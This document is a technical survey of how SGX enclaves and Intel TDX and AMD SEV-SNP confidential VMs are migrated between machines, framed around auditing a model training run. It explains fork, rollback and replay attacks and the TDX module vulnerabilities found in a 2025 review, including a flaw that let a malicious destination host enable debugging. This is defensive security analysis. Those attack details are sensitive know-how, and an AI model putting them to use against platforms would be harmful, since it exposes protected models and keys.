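In Gu's and Alder's protocols, the source enclave either checks the destination itself or relies on another enclave to do so. Two later designs give the migration key to a separate device or service.

Guerreiro and colleagues (2020) use hardware security modules, dedicated devices that store keys and encrypt data without revealing the keys. Nakatsuka and colleagues explain that published attacks on SGX's remote attestation motivated this choice. If an attacker can forge attestation evidence, a protocol that sends keys to any enclave with valid evidence may send them to the attacker. Nakatsuka and colleagues object that ordinary cloud servers lack these modules and that using them slows migration.

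Their own design, CTR, uses a software key service, which can itself be an enclave on any machine. CTR works with existing tools that save a process to disk and restore it later. These tools finish saving before they start restoring, so the source and destination enclaves may never run at the same time and cannot communicate. Instead, the source enclave encrypts its memory under a migration key and deposits the key with the service. The service later gives the key to the destination enclave once that enclave proves it runs the same code. The source can shut down before anyone has chosen a destination, and the destination can be the same machine after a firmware update.

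To prevent forks, the source enclave must block itself from resuming before it releases the encrypted memory, and the service must give each key to only one destination. Nakatsuka and colleagues state the second requirement but leave its implementation open and do not measure it. It is hard to implement because the service has to keep a record of which keys it has released. If the service is an enclave that restarts from old sealed state, its record could be out of date, and it could release a key twice.

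On a cloud virtual machine, saving an application with a one-gigabyte enclave took an average of 0.95 seconds over ten measurements, and restoring it took an average of 2.55 seconds, most of it spent creating the new enclave. In a test with a banking database in a 64-megabyte enclave, throughput fell from about 1,300 to 750 transactions a second and recovered after about 1.4 seconds.

### Large enclaves and short notice

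The time needed to copy an enclave grows with its size. In *Managing Large Enclaves in a Data Center*, Kumar, Panda and Sarangi (2023) found that stopping an enclave and copying everything between their two servers took about 8 seconds for a one-gigabyte enclave and about 160 seconds for a 20-gigabyte one. Their system, OptMig, lets the destination resume almost immediately and fetch the rest of the memory in the background. If the program needs a page that has not arrived yet, it waits while the system fetches that page from the source.

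Neither SGX nor the Linux kernel reports when the resumed program touches a missing page, so the program would read zeros. Kumar and colleagues therefore use a compiler tool that inserts a check before each access to dynamically allocated memory. For seven programs, most with several gigabytes of memory, downtime was 77% to 96% lower than with MigSGX, an earlier system that stops the enclave while it copies.

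Less downtime does not help much when the operator wants the machine back, because A has to stay available until its last memory page has been sent, and that still takes time in proportion to the size of the memory. Splitting the example's 14-terabyte checkpoint between sixty servers gives each about 230 gigabytes. At 8 seconds per gigabyte, the speed on Kumar's one-gigabit network, each server would need about half an hour. A faster network would shorten this, but the training software already writes its checkpoints to shared storage, so it makes more sense to leave them there and migrate only the keys and counters. OptMig does not move sealed data, and Kumar and colleagues refer to Alder's method for that.

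### When the source may stop

The host can delay or drop any message between the two machines, so a migration protocol must specify what happens when a confirmation fails to arrive. If the source gives up its state before the confirmation arrives, a lost message can leave no working copy, but if it waits, both machines may have one.

Alder and Gu have the source disable itself first. Kumar and colleagues also have the destination confirm that it has received the migration key, and the source waits for this confirmation before it begins to save the bulk of its memory for transfer. If no confirmation arrives, the source resumes. A host that suppresses the confirmation gains little, because the destination has the key but is missing most of the memory. Once the source has received the confirmation, it can't resume, so the program is lost if the destination then crashes.

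In TALOS, a framework by Vasileaidis and colleagues, the source waits longer before terminating the original application. It pauses the application and sends its state. The destination starts the application and records its memory layout and the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system as it loads. The destination returns a digest of this record, which the source compares with the expected digest before terminating the original. This check detects a destination that received the state but failed to restore it properly, which ordinary attestation of the program at launch would miss.

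If the host blocks the digest that the source is waiting for, the migration appears to have failed from the source's side, even though the destination is already running. If the source then resumes, there are two copies. TALOS has each machine keep a register of active enclaves to prevent duplicates, but the source's register cannot show what happened on the destination unless a message gets through. Vasileaidis and colleagues also say that TALOS migrates counters with the rest of the state, but the steps they list do not include deleting the source's hardware counters, which is what stops Alder's fork attack.

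Migration takes little time, though the exact figure is somewhat unclear. The reported time for a complete migration is about 550 milliseconds, with each test repeated 1,000 times, but the reported averages for the three phases add up to about 807 milliseconds. Trust is also partly centralised, because an orchestrator certifies each machine once, when it joins, and a dishonest orchestrator could certify a machine of its own. The application also seals its state under a key tied to the program's signer so that the migration service can read it. For an auditor who distrusts the developer, this brings back the weakness of MRSIGNER.

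Wilde and colleagues use timeouts in Keyfort, their toolkit designed for cars and small devices with RISC-V processors. The TEEs on these devices rely on a Security Monitor, trusted firmware that starts and stops enclaves. Keyfort extends the monitor to keep counters in software, block enclaves from running during a migration, and derive a fresh transport key for each migration from the connection between the two monitors and the measurements of both enclaves. If the migration does not finish in time, the source's monitor lets its enclave resume and the destination's monitor destroys the new one.

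Keyfort's monitor controls which enclaves run, so the source enclave does not have to disable itself, and the host cannot restart it from an old file. The monitor also limits how many copies of an enclave can exist on its device and includes that limit in the attestation evidence. A verifier can see that the device allows only one copy, but another device could still run its own. Wilde and colleagues report about 0.7 seconds of downtime for enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of state, which is enough space for a few keys. Keyfort is of no direct use on Intel or AMD servers, because customers cannot add functions to the trusted firmware.

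Keyfort can also update an enclave to a newer version without losing its state, but only on the same device. When an enclave moves to another device, the source and destination enclaves must have the same measurement, as in Alder's protocol. A developer therefore could not change the training code and the machine in the same restart, and would have to do one after the other.

| Design | What moves | What else it trusts | When the source can disappear |
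|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Enclave memory | The enclave's owner, at first launch | After sending the migration key |
| Alder and colleagues | Sealing key and counters | Migration Enclaves and the provider's certificates | After the destination confirms receipt |
| Nakatsuka and colleagues | Enclave memory | A key service | After saving its memory and depositing the key |
| Kumar and colleagues | Enclave memory, mostly in the background | Nothing beyond the added library | After the last page has left |
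| Vasileaidis and colleagues | Application state | An orchestrator and a migration service on each machine | After checking the destination's digest |
| Wilde and colleagues | Application state | The Security Monitors on both devices | After both monitors finish the migration |

### A can hand over, but B cannot

Alder's protocol suits the first restart in the example. The operator announces that it will preempt A, so the enclave saves the checkpoint from step 10,000 and starts the migration. B receives the Migration Sealing Key and the counter value 10, unwraps the checkpoint key and loads the checkpoint from shared storage. If B isn't ready, A's Migration Enclave can hold the data until it is, because preemption removes the customer's virtual machine but normally leaves the physical machine running. With CTR's key service, even the physical machine could be switched off.

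B fails without notice at step 17,400, and every step that Alder's protocol expects of the source is now impossible:

- B cannot send the Migration Sealing Key. A copy is on disk, but B wrapped it under a key that only its own chip can derive.
- B cannot send its counter value, so C has no way to learn that there were 17 checkpoints.
- B cannot delete its counters, so nothing prevents it from continuing if it comes back.

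The other protocols that use a direct connection between the two machines fail in the same way. Gu's control thread no longer exists, OptMig has no source to fetch pages from, and TALOS has nothing to export the state. Under Keyfort, the new enclave on C would wait for B's monitor until the timeout and then be destroyed.

If the failure is temporary and B's machine restarts with its disk and counters intact, the enclave can unseal its state, confirm that 17 is the latest version and migrate to C as usual. The operator loses only the repair time. If the processor or motherboard is broken, or the machine never comes back, the enclave can no longer migrate from it.

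Storing a copy of the Migration Sealing Key elsewhere in advance would let C read the checkpoints, but C would still have to create a new counter and accept whatever version the host supplied. The recovery procedure itself would therefore allow Alder's rollback attack.

CTR comes closer because the source has to be alive only when it saves its state. B could have saved itself at step 17,000 and left the key with the service. But the source is supposed to stop after saving, and B trained for another 400 steps. Nakatsuka and colleagues allow a developer to let the source resume, and they acknowledge that this amounts to forking the enclave. Regular checkpoints need this exception, so CTR's protection against forks does not cover them. If B has only lost its network connection, it may still be training when C receives the key.

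Gu and colleagues treat saving and resuming separately from migration because they see no technical difference between a legitimate resumption and a rollback attack. To save its state, the enclave encrypts its checkpoint under a key from its owner. A replacement enclave has to prove what code it runs and then ask the owner for the key. This works even when B has failed. The owner logs every request and can ask the operator to justify a suspicious one.

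The log only helps someone who trusts the owner. In a training run, the owner would normally be the developer, who could approve a return to step 12,000 and leave it out of the log. An auditor would need a different party to hold the key and the log.

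## Migrating a confidential VM under Intel TDX

Intel TDX moves a whole confidential VM without involving the software inside it, so the training program needs no changes. The SGX protocols, by contrast, need the enclave's help. Intel (2025) describes the TDX migration protocol in its specification for the TDX module, which manages these VMs.

Migration moves everything in the virtual machine's protected memory, including the checkpoint key and the run signing key. If the operator moved the example's training run from A to B this way, B would continue where A stopped, without loading a checkpoint or starting a new segment, and would keep signing records with the same key.

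The host on each machine still runs the migration. It calls the TDX module's export and import functions and sends the encrypted output over the network. The TDX modules enforce the rules together with a small confidential VM on each machine called the Migration TD (trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential VM). Here, "the guest" means the confidential VM that moves.

### Binding the Migration TD

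The Migration TD decides whether a guest may move to a particular machine and helps the two TDX modules exchange keys. One Migration TD can serve several guests. It doesn't have to run all the time, but it must run until the key exchange is complete.

The developer has to plan for migration before the guest first starts. The host must create the guest with an attribute that marks it as migratable. Before the TDX module finalises the guest's measurement, the host must also either bind a Migration TD to the guest or register the Migration TD's hash and bind the TD itself later. A training run that starts without these preparations cannot migrate if the operator later preempts its machine.

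The guest's attestation evidence includes the migratable attribute and a hash computed from the Migration TD's own attestation report. A verifier can therefore see from the start that the guest is allowed to migrate, and can check which program controls the migration.

However, the host can select which fields of the Migration TD's report go into the hash. The report always includes a measurement of the Migration TD's initial code and data, which may include a basic migration policy. Intel expects the Migration TD's developers to record later policy changes in its runtime measurement registers, and recommends that the hash cover these registers. If the hash leaves them out, somebody could loosen the policy without changing the hash that the verifier sees.

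### Checking the destination and exchanging keys

Before A's host can export anything, the two machines set up a session:

1. B's host creates an empty guest to receive the state, and binds a Migration TD to it.
2. The Migration TDs on A and B typically send each other quotes, check them and open an encrypted channel. The hosts carry the messages but cannot read what passes through the channel.
3. A's Migration TD compares B's evidence with its migration policy, which might require a minimum TCB version or certain processor features.
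4. Each TDX module generates a random key for encrypting what it will send. The Migration TD on that machine reads the key and passes it through the channel to the other Migration TD, which writes it into its own TDX module as the decryption key.
5. The Migration TDs agree on a version of the migration protocol that both modules support.

TDX doesn't prescribe a migration policy, so whoever writes the Migration TD decides which machines are acceptable. According to Intel, the guest's effective trusted computing base therefore extends to every machine in the migration pool. Even a guest that never migrates is only as safe as the least secure machine its policy accepts, because the host could move it there.

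Intel's specification is inconsistent about how session keys are generated. According to its glossary, the source's Migration TD generates a single key. According to its chapters on the key exchange, the TDX modules generate two keys, one for each direction. Swidowski and colleagues also describe the TDX module as generating the keys. The glossary entry is probably left over from an earlier design, but Intel does not say which versions of the module, if any, worked that way. A designer should follow the key exchange chapters.

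The Migration TDs still have access to both keys, so preventing forks depends on their code as well as on the TDX module. The module generates a new key each time the Migration TD reads one, and Intel warns that a Migration TD must never send the same key to two peers, because the host could then fork the guest by migrating it to two machines.

### Copying the memory

During a live migration, the guest continues to run on A while its host exports most of the memory. A's TDX module encrypts each page or group of pages and attaches a header with an authentication tag to form a migration bundle. The host can read the header, which it needs to call the right import function on B, but B's module rejects the bundle if anyone has changed the header or the data.

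The encryption uses AES-256-GCM, which becomes insecure if the same initialisation value is used twice with one key. TDX builds this value from a 64-bit counter and the number of the stream that carries the bundle. The counter advances for every bundle, even one that the host throws away, and each migration session uses new keys.

Encryption alone would not stop the host from delivering an old copy of a page. Suppose A exports a page of model weights, the training software updates it, and A exports it again. If B kept the first copy, it would resume with a mixture of old and new weights. TDX has several defences against this:

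- A's module detects when the guest changes a page that it has already exported, and requires the host to export the page again.
- The bundles in each stream carry sequence numbers, so B's module can reject those that arrive out of order.
- The source divides the migration into epochs, and B's module accepts each page at most once per epoch.
- Between epochs, A's module sends a token with the total number of bundles so far. B's module uses it to check that none are missing, and then refuses bundles from older epochs.

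The host eventually pauses the guest on A, and none of the guest's virtual processors can run after that. A then exports the processor registers, the remaining control data and the pages that have changed since their last export. If the guest uses TDX Connect, Intel's extension for attaching protected devices, the host has to detach those devices before the pause.

Live migration probably saves less time for training than for most other work. An optimizer that runs inside the guest rewrites the weights and both running averages at every step, so the source machine may have to send most of those pages repeatedly. With one terabyte of memory, a single pass takes at least 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit network. Pausing the training and copying everything once may be just as quick.

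### How TDX prevents two running copies

Once the guest has paused and A has exported its latest state, A's TDX module produces a start token, a special epoch token authenticated with the session key. The token guarantees to B's module that A will not run the guest again unless B gives the guest up. A's module won't produce the token while any exported page is out of date.

B's module accepts the start token only if all the required state has arrived. B's host can then commit the migration, which allows B to run the guest.

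| Stage | Can A run the guest? | Can B run the guest? | Who can cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory before the pause | Yes | No | A's host |
| Paused, no start token yet | Only after cancelling | No | A's host |
| Start token issued | No | Not before committing | B's host, with an abort token |
| Migration committed | No | Yes | Nobody |

Before the start token exists, A's host can cancel the migration without B's involvement, because B cannot yet run the guest. After that, cancelling requires an abort token from B's TDX module. To produce one, B's module permanently blocks its imported copy from running, and B's host can only destroy that copy. A's module checks the abort token and lets the original guest resume. Once B's module has committed the migration, it can no longer produce an abort token.

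The design prevents duplication but can lose the guest. Suppose A has issued the start token and B crashes before committing or aborting. A still has the guest's complete memory, but its module blocks the guest from running without an abort token. The operator has to destroy the guest and return to the last checkpoint on disk. A malicious host can cause the same loss by withholding the token, but it could have stopped the guest anyway.

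B's host can also commit before all the memory has arrived and fetch the remaining pages later, much as OptMig does for large enclaves. Training resumes sooner, but A must stay available until it has sent the last page. Guests that use TDX Connect cannot migrate this way.

These rules cover the guest's memory and processor state but not its files. The host could start a new guest on machine D from an old checkpoint while B continues the migrated run, and D's TDX module would treat this as an ordinary launch. Whether D could decrypt the checkpoint depends on who controls the checkpoint key.

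Migration can also leave an honest operator with sealed files that the guest can't open. If the guest used an SGX helper enclave on A to seal its checkpoint key, the helper on B derives a different sealing key. Training continues after the move because the guest still has the checkpoint key in memory, but if B reboots, the guest cannot unseal the old wrapped copy. The software therefore has to wrap the checkpoint key again on B before any reboot, even though TDX does not notify it of the move.

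### Live migration, cold migration and stored snapshots

In a live migration, the guest pauses only briefly. Intel aims to keep the pause shorter than the TCP timeout so that remote connections survive. This would help a training run spread over many servers, because the others could wait for the one that moves. In a cold migration, the guest stays suspended throughout, and its connections may break. The training software would then have to reconnect its servers or restart the job.

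Both kinds need the source and destination machines to be running during the transfer. The destination can't be chosen later, because B's Migration TD takes part in the key exchange and B's module has to accept the start token.

Intel also describes a third scenario, "Image Snapshot and Jumpstart", and marks it as not supported. The host would export an image of the guest before any destination was available, store it indefinitely, and load it after the source had gone. Intel says this has additional security requirements, which the specification doesn't address.

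Intel does not list those requirements, but the protocol suggests some of them. Somebody would have to keep the decryption key until a destination was available. Something would also have to stop the host from loading the image twice, or loading an older image after the guest had continued running. In an ordinary migration, the two running TDX modules prevent both.

For a preempted job, the outcome depends on when the replacement machine becomes available:

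- If B is ready before A has to stop, and the notice is long enough to copy the memory, the operator can migrate the guest.
- If A has to stop before B is available, the operator cannot store the running guest in the meantime. The training software has to save a checkpoint, and a new guest on B has to obtain the checkpoint key and load it.
- If the source fails without notice, as B does in the example, migration is impossible and C has to start from the last checkpoint.

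The CTR design for enclaves handles the middle case better, because its key service holds the migration key in the meantime. Intel suggests that a TDX guest could restore a hibernated image of itself. A training checkpoint already lets a new guest restore the state that matters, but the guest still needs a way to get the key. TDX migration can therefore reduce restarts from checkpoints but cannot replace the checkpoints.

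### What a verifier sees after a move

The guest's measurements move with it. At the start, the migration copies the register that records the guest's initial contents, along with the settings that never change. It copies the four runtime registers during the pause, because the guest can add to them until then. If the boot chain measured the training script on A, new evidence from B contains the same measurement.

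Other parts of the evidence describe the current machine. B's processor and TDX module supply their own TCB versions, which may differ from A's. B's module also recalculates the hash of the Migration TD, using the one bound on B. These fields can stay the same if both machines have the same versions and use the same Migration TD with the same settings.

B's own hardware attestation key signs the new evidence, so a verifier who compares quotes from before and after the move can tell that the platform has changed. However, Intel's account of attestation after migration mentions no field that records a move or the machines the guest has run on. A verifier who sees quotes only from A and C would not learn that the guest ran on B in between.

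A verifier also has to request new evidence to see any change. Intel does not require another attestation after a migration, reasoning that the original evidence already identified the Migration TD and its policy. This may be enough for a developer who wants to know that the model stays secret, but an auditor who wants to know where each part of the run took place needs more.

The training software could request a new quote at each checkpoint and include its hash in the signed records. If the platform changed between steps 10,000 and 11,000, the auditor could see that from the two quotes, but not the exact step. If the guest left A and returned between checkpoints, the auditor could still miss both moves.

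Migration can interrupt attestation. If the guest moves from A to B after A's TDX module produces a local report but before the quoting enclave turns it into a quote, B's quoting enclave rejects the report. The guest has to request a new report, so the software should retry before treating the failure as evidence of tampering.

### What Google and Microsoft reviewed

Live migration makes the trusted code much larger. Swidowski and colleagues report that version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0. Its main new features are live migration and the ability to run virtual machines inside a guest. Of the additional lines, 8,034 define metadata, processor configurations and the state tables that migration needs.

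Google carried out the review with Intel in the second and third quarters of 2025 and published it in February 2026. The reviewers had the module's source code and a machine for testing attacks. They concentrated on changes since version 1.0 and briefly examined the software that loads the module. Existing static analysis tools found little, and the team also used Google's Gemini language model to help analyse the code.

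They excluded several components that a migration relies on, including the SGX quoting enclave, the host's virtualisation software and MCHECK, Intel's closed-source check of the platform's configuration. They also left out the Migration TD because it "wasn't considered ready", and they did not look for attacks that reveal a guest's pattern of memory accesses.

The review found five vulnerabilities. The severity scores use a common scale from 0 to 10.

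| Vulnerability | Score | Where the error was | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Importing a guest's fixed settings | Full access to a migratable guest |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Reading imported metadata | Data from the TDX module's memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Handling a guest's access to certain processor registers | Data from the TDX module's memory |
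| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Releasing a guest's memory encryption resources | Partial information about memory contents |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Binding a Migration TD | Data from the TDX module's memory |

The three vulnerabilities that score 4.1 involve speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it has finished a safety check. It later discards the result, but an attacker may be able to infer secret data from traces left in the cache.

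Three of the five errors were in functions for importing guests or binding a Migration TD. The reviewers also listed eleven other bugs and weaknesses that Intel did not classify as vulnerabilities.

Microsoft had also reviewed version 1.5 with Intel, including its support for live migration. According to Swidowski and colleagues, that review found several vulnerabilities in the TDX module too. Both reviews found serious errors, and some of those Google found were still in the latest production release at the time. A developer who needs migration can expect to install more fixes.

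### A protected guest that became debuggable

CVE-2025-30513 was the most serious of the five because it let a malicious destination host turn on debugging for a guest during import. Debugging gives the host access to the guest's private memory and processor state, and TDX normally forbids it for migratable guests.

The TDX module checked this rule when it imported the guest's attributes. But importing all the fixed settings can take several calls, and the module did not record that an import had begun. The host could therefore still call the function that sets up an ordinary new guest, which could change attributes the module had already checked. The module did not check the complete settings again before finishing the import.

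The guest's owner could not have prevented this attack by checking the source more carefully, because in the reviewers' scenario the source host was honest, the guest had passed attestation, and the Migration TD was trustworthy. The attacker controlled only the destination host. In a simpler version, the same malicious host acted as both source and destination, so the attack needed only one machine.

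For a training run, this could expose the checkpoint key, the run signing key and the model. The host could also cancel the migration after reading the memory and let the original guest continue on A. New evidence from A would still show debugging turned off, so the auditor would have no obvious sign that somebody else could now sign the run's records.

Intel fixed the error by adding a state, START_IMPORT. The TDX module enters this state when an import begins and then refuses the ordinary setup function. According to Swidowski and colleagues, module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 onwards fix all five vulnerabilities, and the required version depends on the platform. Intel supplied the updates between September and December 2025, and planned to start changing the attestation results for unpatched machines after the public disclosure on 10 February 2026. Google found no evidence that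 anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its confidential VM customers.

Until the fix was fully deployed, the reviewers advised customers to use the attestation report to confirm that migration was disabled. Customers who enable migration need a policy that rejects unpatched destinations, because updating A does not protect a guest if its Migration TD will send it to a machine with the old module.

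### The Migration TD's code

Intel's *MigTD* is an open-source implementation of the Migration TD in Rust. In late 2025, it included unit tests and fuzzing tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to find errors, but Intel still described it as sample code to show the concept. That description and Google's decision to leave MigTD out of the review suggest that it was not yet ready for production. Because any vendor can write a Migration TD, anyone planning to use TDX migration should ask the cloud provider which one it runs and who has reviewed it.

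Intel uses the term "pre-migration" for the stage in which two Migration TDs connect, check each other and exchange keys. The host must bind the guests before triggering this stage on both machines. The network connection must be ready within eight seconds, a limit the operator cannot change. The instructions for one of the communication methods still rely on a workaround to start the process.

The program reports different errors when it cannot obtain a quote and when the other machine's quote fails the migration policy. This helps an operator see why a destination was rejected, for example because its firmware was too old. If the operator learns of the rejection only after announcing the preemption, there may not be enough time to find another machine. Running the checks on spare machines in advance would reduce that risk.

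An auditor needs to know how the provider built the Migration TD. Intel's normal build includes a production policy based on the platform type and the TCB version. Another of Intel's example build commands includes the option "test_disable_ra_and_accept_all", which apparently turns off remote attestation and accepts any destination. Such a build might be useful for testing, but it would let a host send a real guest to an environment that nobody had checked.

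The hash in the guest's evidence should distinguish the two builds if the host includes the relevant measurement. To know which hash to expect, the auditor must rebuild the program or trust someone who has. Intel supplies a container for rebuilding it, because the build produces the same file only if the user name and source code path match. Intel also supplies a tool that calculates the expected hash from the finished file and the Migration TD's configuration.

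## Migrating a confidential VM under AMD SEV and SEV-SNP

AMD has had two designs for moving a confidential VM. In the older SEV and SEV-ES, the firmware on the source machine checks the destination. In SEV-SNP, a migration agent, itself a confidential VM, does this. The agent performs some of the functions of Intel's TDX module, but AMD specifies little of its behaviour, so an auditor has to know exactly which agent a training run used.

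### SEV and SEV-ES: the firmware checks the destination

SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypts a guest's memory. SEV-ES followed a year later and also protects the processor registers. Paradžik and colleagues note that both assume a hypervisor that may have bugs but is not malicious.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* lists the commands for a migration:

1. The source's host gives its firmware the guest's policy and the certificates for the destination, including one for the destination's Diffie-Hellman key.
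2. The firmware authenticates the destination and sets up an encryption context for the transfer.
3. The firmware encrypts the guest's memory region by region, and the hosts carry the result to the destination's firmware, which loads it into a new guest.
4. The source's host ends the migration, and its firmware deletes the encryption context. Until then the host can cancel and choose another destination.

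The guest's secrecy thus depends on the destination's certificates. Buhren and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker with keys extracted from AMD's firmware could make the source accept a false destination. The source's firmware would then encrypt the guest's memory so that the attacker could decrypt it. In a training run, the attacker would get the model, the checkpoint key and the run signing key, even if the source machine was sound. SEV-SNP makes such attacks harder by deriving the hardware attestation key partly from the TCB version, so a verifier can reject signatures from outdated firmware.

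In *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs*, Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik report that the older design was also slow, because the security processor could not encrypt pages fast enough to copy all of a guest's memory. They propose a migration handler, a small program inside the guest's protected memory that encrypts the pages on the main processor. The guest's owner would check the launch measurements on both machines before supplying the transport key, so the firmware would no longer have sole control over where the guest could be moved.

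Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik also point out that neither SEV nor SEV-ES prevents replay, so a host could drop some memory pages or deliver old copies. An outside auditor would be unlikely to notice the migration, because SEV and SEV-ES attest a guest only at launch and only to its owner.

### The migration agent

SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted. In AMD's design, the migration agent enforces the guest's migration policy and supplies the VMRK, one of the possible roots of the guest's sealing keys.

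As with TDX, the developer has to plan for migration before the guest launches, because the guest's policy must allow an agent and the host must bind the agent at launch. A guest can have only one agent at a time, but one agent can manage many guests.

AMD does not specify how two agents authenticate each other or how they send the guest's data between machines. Two SNP agents from different providers could therefore have nothing in common except the commands they send to AMD's firmware. TDX also lets the author of the Migration TD choose the policy, but Intel defines the protocol between the two TDX modules.

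### Moving the pages and the guest context

The firmware keeps a record called the guest context, which contains the guest's keys, launch measurement, policy and identifiers. The exported context is less than a kilobyte long, and the agent handles only this record. The host moves the encrypted memory:

1. A's host has the firmware swap out every page of the guest's memory. The firmware encrypts each page under the Offline Encryption Key (OEK), and records its authentication tag, address and permissions in a metadata entry.
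2. The metadata entries fill pages of their own, which the host swaps out in the same way until one entry is left. The firmware can store this root entry in the guest context.
3. The host asks the agent to export the guest. The firmware checks that this agent belongs to the guest, sends it the context over an encrypted channel, and stops the guest from running on A.
4. The agent sends the context to a trusted location, typically another agent on B.
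5. B's host creates an empty context, and B's agent imports the guest's context into it. The host then swaps the memory back in.

The root entry protects against the replay that Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik worried about. It authenticates the last metadata page, whose entries authenticate further pages, and so on down to the guest's data. If the host gives B an old copy of a page, the tag does not match.

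This procedure pauses training for the whole transfer, because the guest cannot run without its memory. The transfer could take a long time, since swapping relies on the security processor, which Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik found too slow under SEV.

Machine B does not have to be ready when machine A stops. Paradžik and colleagues note that the host can save a swapped-out guest to disk and resume it later. AMD's export and import commands do not require both machines to be running at once, so an agent could keep the context somewhere safe until B became available. Intel describes a similar use of stored snapshots but does not support it. This could be an advantage of SEV-SNP for a preempted training job that has no replacement machine yet.

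### Preventing a second copy

A stored guest is easier to duplicate. After A exports the guest, A's firmware will not run that copy again, but B's firmware cannot detect whether another machine has already imported the same context. B's firmware checks that the destination context is unused and that the root entry is marked valid. It does not require anything like TDX's start token from the source.

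The agents therefore have to prevent forks and rollback. If an agent sends the context from A to both B and D, both machines can continue the run. If it keeps the context after B has started, the host can later restore the guest as it was at step 10,000, provided the host also kept the encrypted pages. An agent could record that it had used the context and refuse to use it again, but that record would have to survive a restart of the agent, a problem CTR's key service also has.

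The agent also sees the context unencrypted, and could read the guest's memory if it had the OEK and the host's encrypted pages. It can alter the context too, and AMD warns that a host relying on one of the flags must trust the agent not to change that flag. The context includes the launch measurement, and AMD lists no check on import that would detect a change to it. A malicious agent could probably import a modified training program under the original program's measurement. AMD therefore includes the agent in the guest's trusted computing base and tells verifiers to check the attestation reports of both the agent and the guest.

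AMD also describes a faster method in which the guest helps. The developer includes an Initial Migration Image, a program that can rebuild the guest from pages it receives, and the firmware measures this program separately at launch. The destination starts only the migration image, and its firmware checks that the measurement matches. The guest on A can still run so that it can send its own memory. The firmware does not stop the guest afterwards. AMD expects the migration image inside the guest to stop it, so an auditor would have to read the image's code as well as the agent's.

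AMD's documentation is inconsistent about whether a guest without a migration agent can move. AMD rules this out in its overview of migration unless the guest shuts down, but its description of the export command allows such a guest to export itself. A matching command lets a copy on the destination take over the context. The command descriptions are more likely to be right, so a policy that forbids an agent may not prevent migration, although the guest's own software would have to cooperate.

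### Which sealed data the guest can reopen

The guest context includes the VMRK, so B's firmware can derive the same VMRK-based sealing keys as A's. An ordinary import also preserves the other inputs the firmware always uses to derive them, such as the host's launch data and the owner's key. If the training software wrapped its checkpoint key under a VMRK-based key, it can still unwrap the checkpoint key after a reboot on B, as long as the reboot keeps the guest context.

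This can still fail if the guest included A's TCB version in the key derivation and B has older firmware. The data then stay sealed until the operator updates B. A guest that migrates without an agent takes the host data and owner's key from its launch on B. If either differs from A's, the guest derives a different sealing key and can't unseal the data.

Keys derived from the VLEK probably still work after the move too, but a guest that has used the VCEK must wrap its checkpoint key again on machine B while the key is still in memory.

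After B's crash, the agent could install B's VMRK in the new guest on C, because the firmware accepts the VMRK that a guest's agent sends during launch. C could then derive the old sealing key and open the checkpoint from step 17,000.

In an earlier version of their paper, Paradžik and colleagues proved that, in their model, the host cannot install one VMRK in several guests by replaying the agent's message. An agent that reuses a VMRK for crash recovery deliberately installs it in more than one guest, so the agent itself has to make sure that B has really stopped and that only one successor receives the secret.

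### REPORT_ID and REPORT_ID_MA

AMD's attestation reports contain two identifiers that might seem useful for tracking a run. REPORT_ID is a random number that the firmware generates for the guest, and REPORT_ID_MA is the REPORT_ID of the guest's migration agent.

AMD contradicts itself about what happens to REPORT_ID in a migration. It says the identifier lasts for the guest's lifetime and lists it among the fields that migrate, but in the import procedure, B's firmware generates a new one. If the firmware follows that procedure, REPORT_ID changes with every move, and an auditor cannot use it to connect A's records with B's.

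REPORT_ID_MA does not solve the problem, because all guests with the same agent share it and it changes if B has a different agent. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024), a draft for representing AMD's reports in a standard format, treats REPORT_ID_MA as a possible identifier for a guest instance that an agent has moved from another machine. This is hard to reconcile with AMD's definition, and the draft expired in February 2025.

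The auditor can check the agent by obtaining the agent's own report and confirming that its REPORT_ID matches the REPORT_ID_MA in the VM's report. The auditor has to repeat this check after each move to a machine with another agent. The training software could store both reports with every checkpoint, so that the auditor doesn't have to ask for the agent's report months after the agent has gone.

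The guest's report also gives the chip's identifier, unless the host has hidden it. The identifier matters most when the provider signs reports with the VLEK, because that key does not distinguish one machine from another. The TCB fields are less helpful. AMD defines one of them, LAUNCH_TCB, as the firmware version when the guest "was launched or imported", but elsewhere lists it as a value that migrates with the guest, so it could describe either A or B.

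Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request a report about a guest. The firmware fills the guest's data field in these reports with zeros, so a report can show where a guest is running but cannot be tied to a run signing key or an auditor's fresh challenge.

### What the formal analysis proved

Paradžik and colleagues examined SEV-SNP's commands with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove security properties of protocols. They wrote rules for what the guest, its owner, the migration agent and the firmware can do in each state. The adversary in their model carries every message and can alter, replay or withhold any of them, but cannot break the cryptography.

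For each property, Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates it. One property is that the adversary never learns a certain communication key unless it has compromised that key first. If Tamarin finds a violation, that sequence is a formal attack. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for any number of guests and any order of commands. Tamarin may also run forever without an answer, so the researchers had to guide some searches.

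AMD's specification did not define security properties for the interface, so the researchers chose their own. They analysed nearly a hundred properties and proved most of the critical ones, including secrecy of keys and correct use of encryption. The earlier version of the paper also reports a proof that an agent cannot migrate guests it does not manage.

The proofs cover only what is in the model, which leaves out the details of memory encryption. The earlier version also omits firmware updates and assumes two agents that can migrate guests securely. A provider's actual agent could have errors that the analysis would never find.

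### Messages that belong to no platform

The main weakness that Paradžik and colleagues found is in the messages a guest sends to ask the firmware for reports and keys. The guest numbers these messages and encrypts them with a communication key. Both the key and the message count migrate with the guest, and the messages contain no platform identifier.

AMD's specification seems to allow the following sequence. The guest requests a report on A, but the host withholds the request and migrates the guest to B. The host then delivers the request to B's firmware, which accepts it because it has the same key and count. The guest receives a report about B in response to a request it made on A. Under TDX, B's quoting enclave rejects a report from A.

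In the researchers' model, this independence from the platform leads to attacks on several authentication and attestation properties, including the integrity of attestation reports, which is partially lost. A report attached to a training run's signed records could then identify a different machine from the one that did the work.

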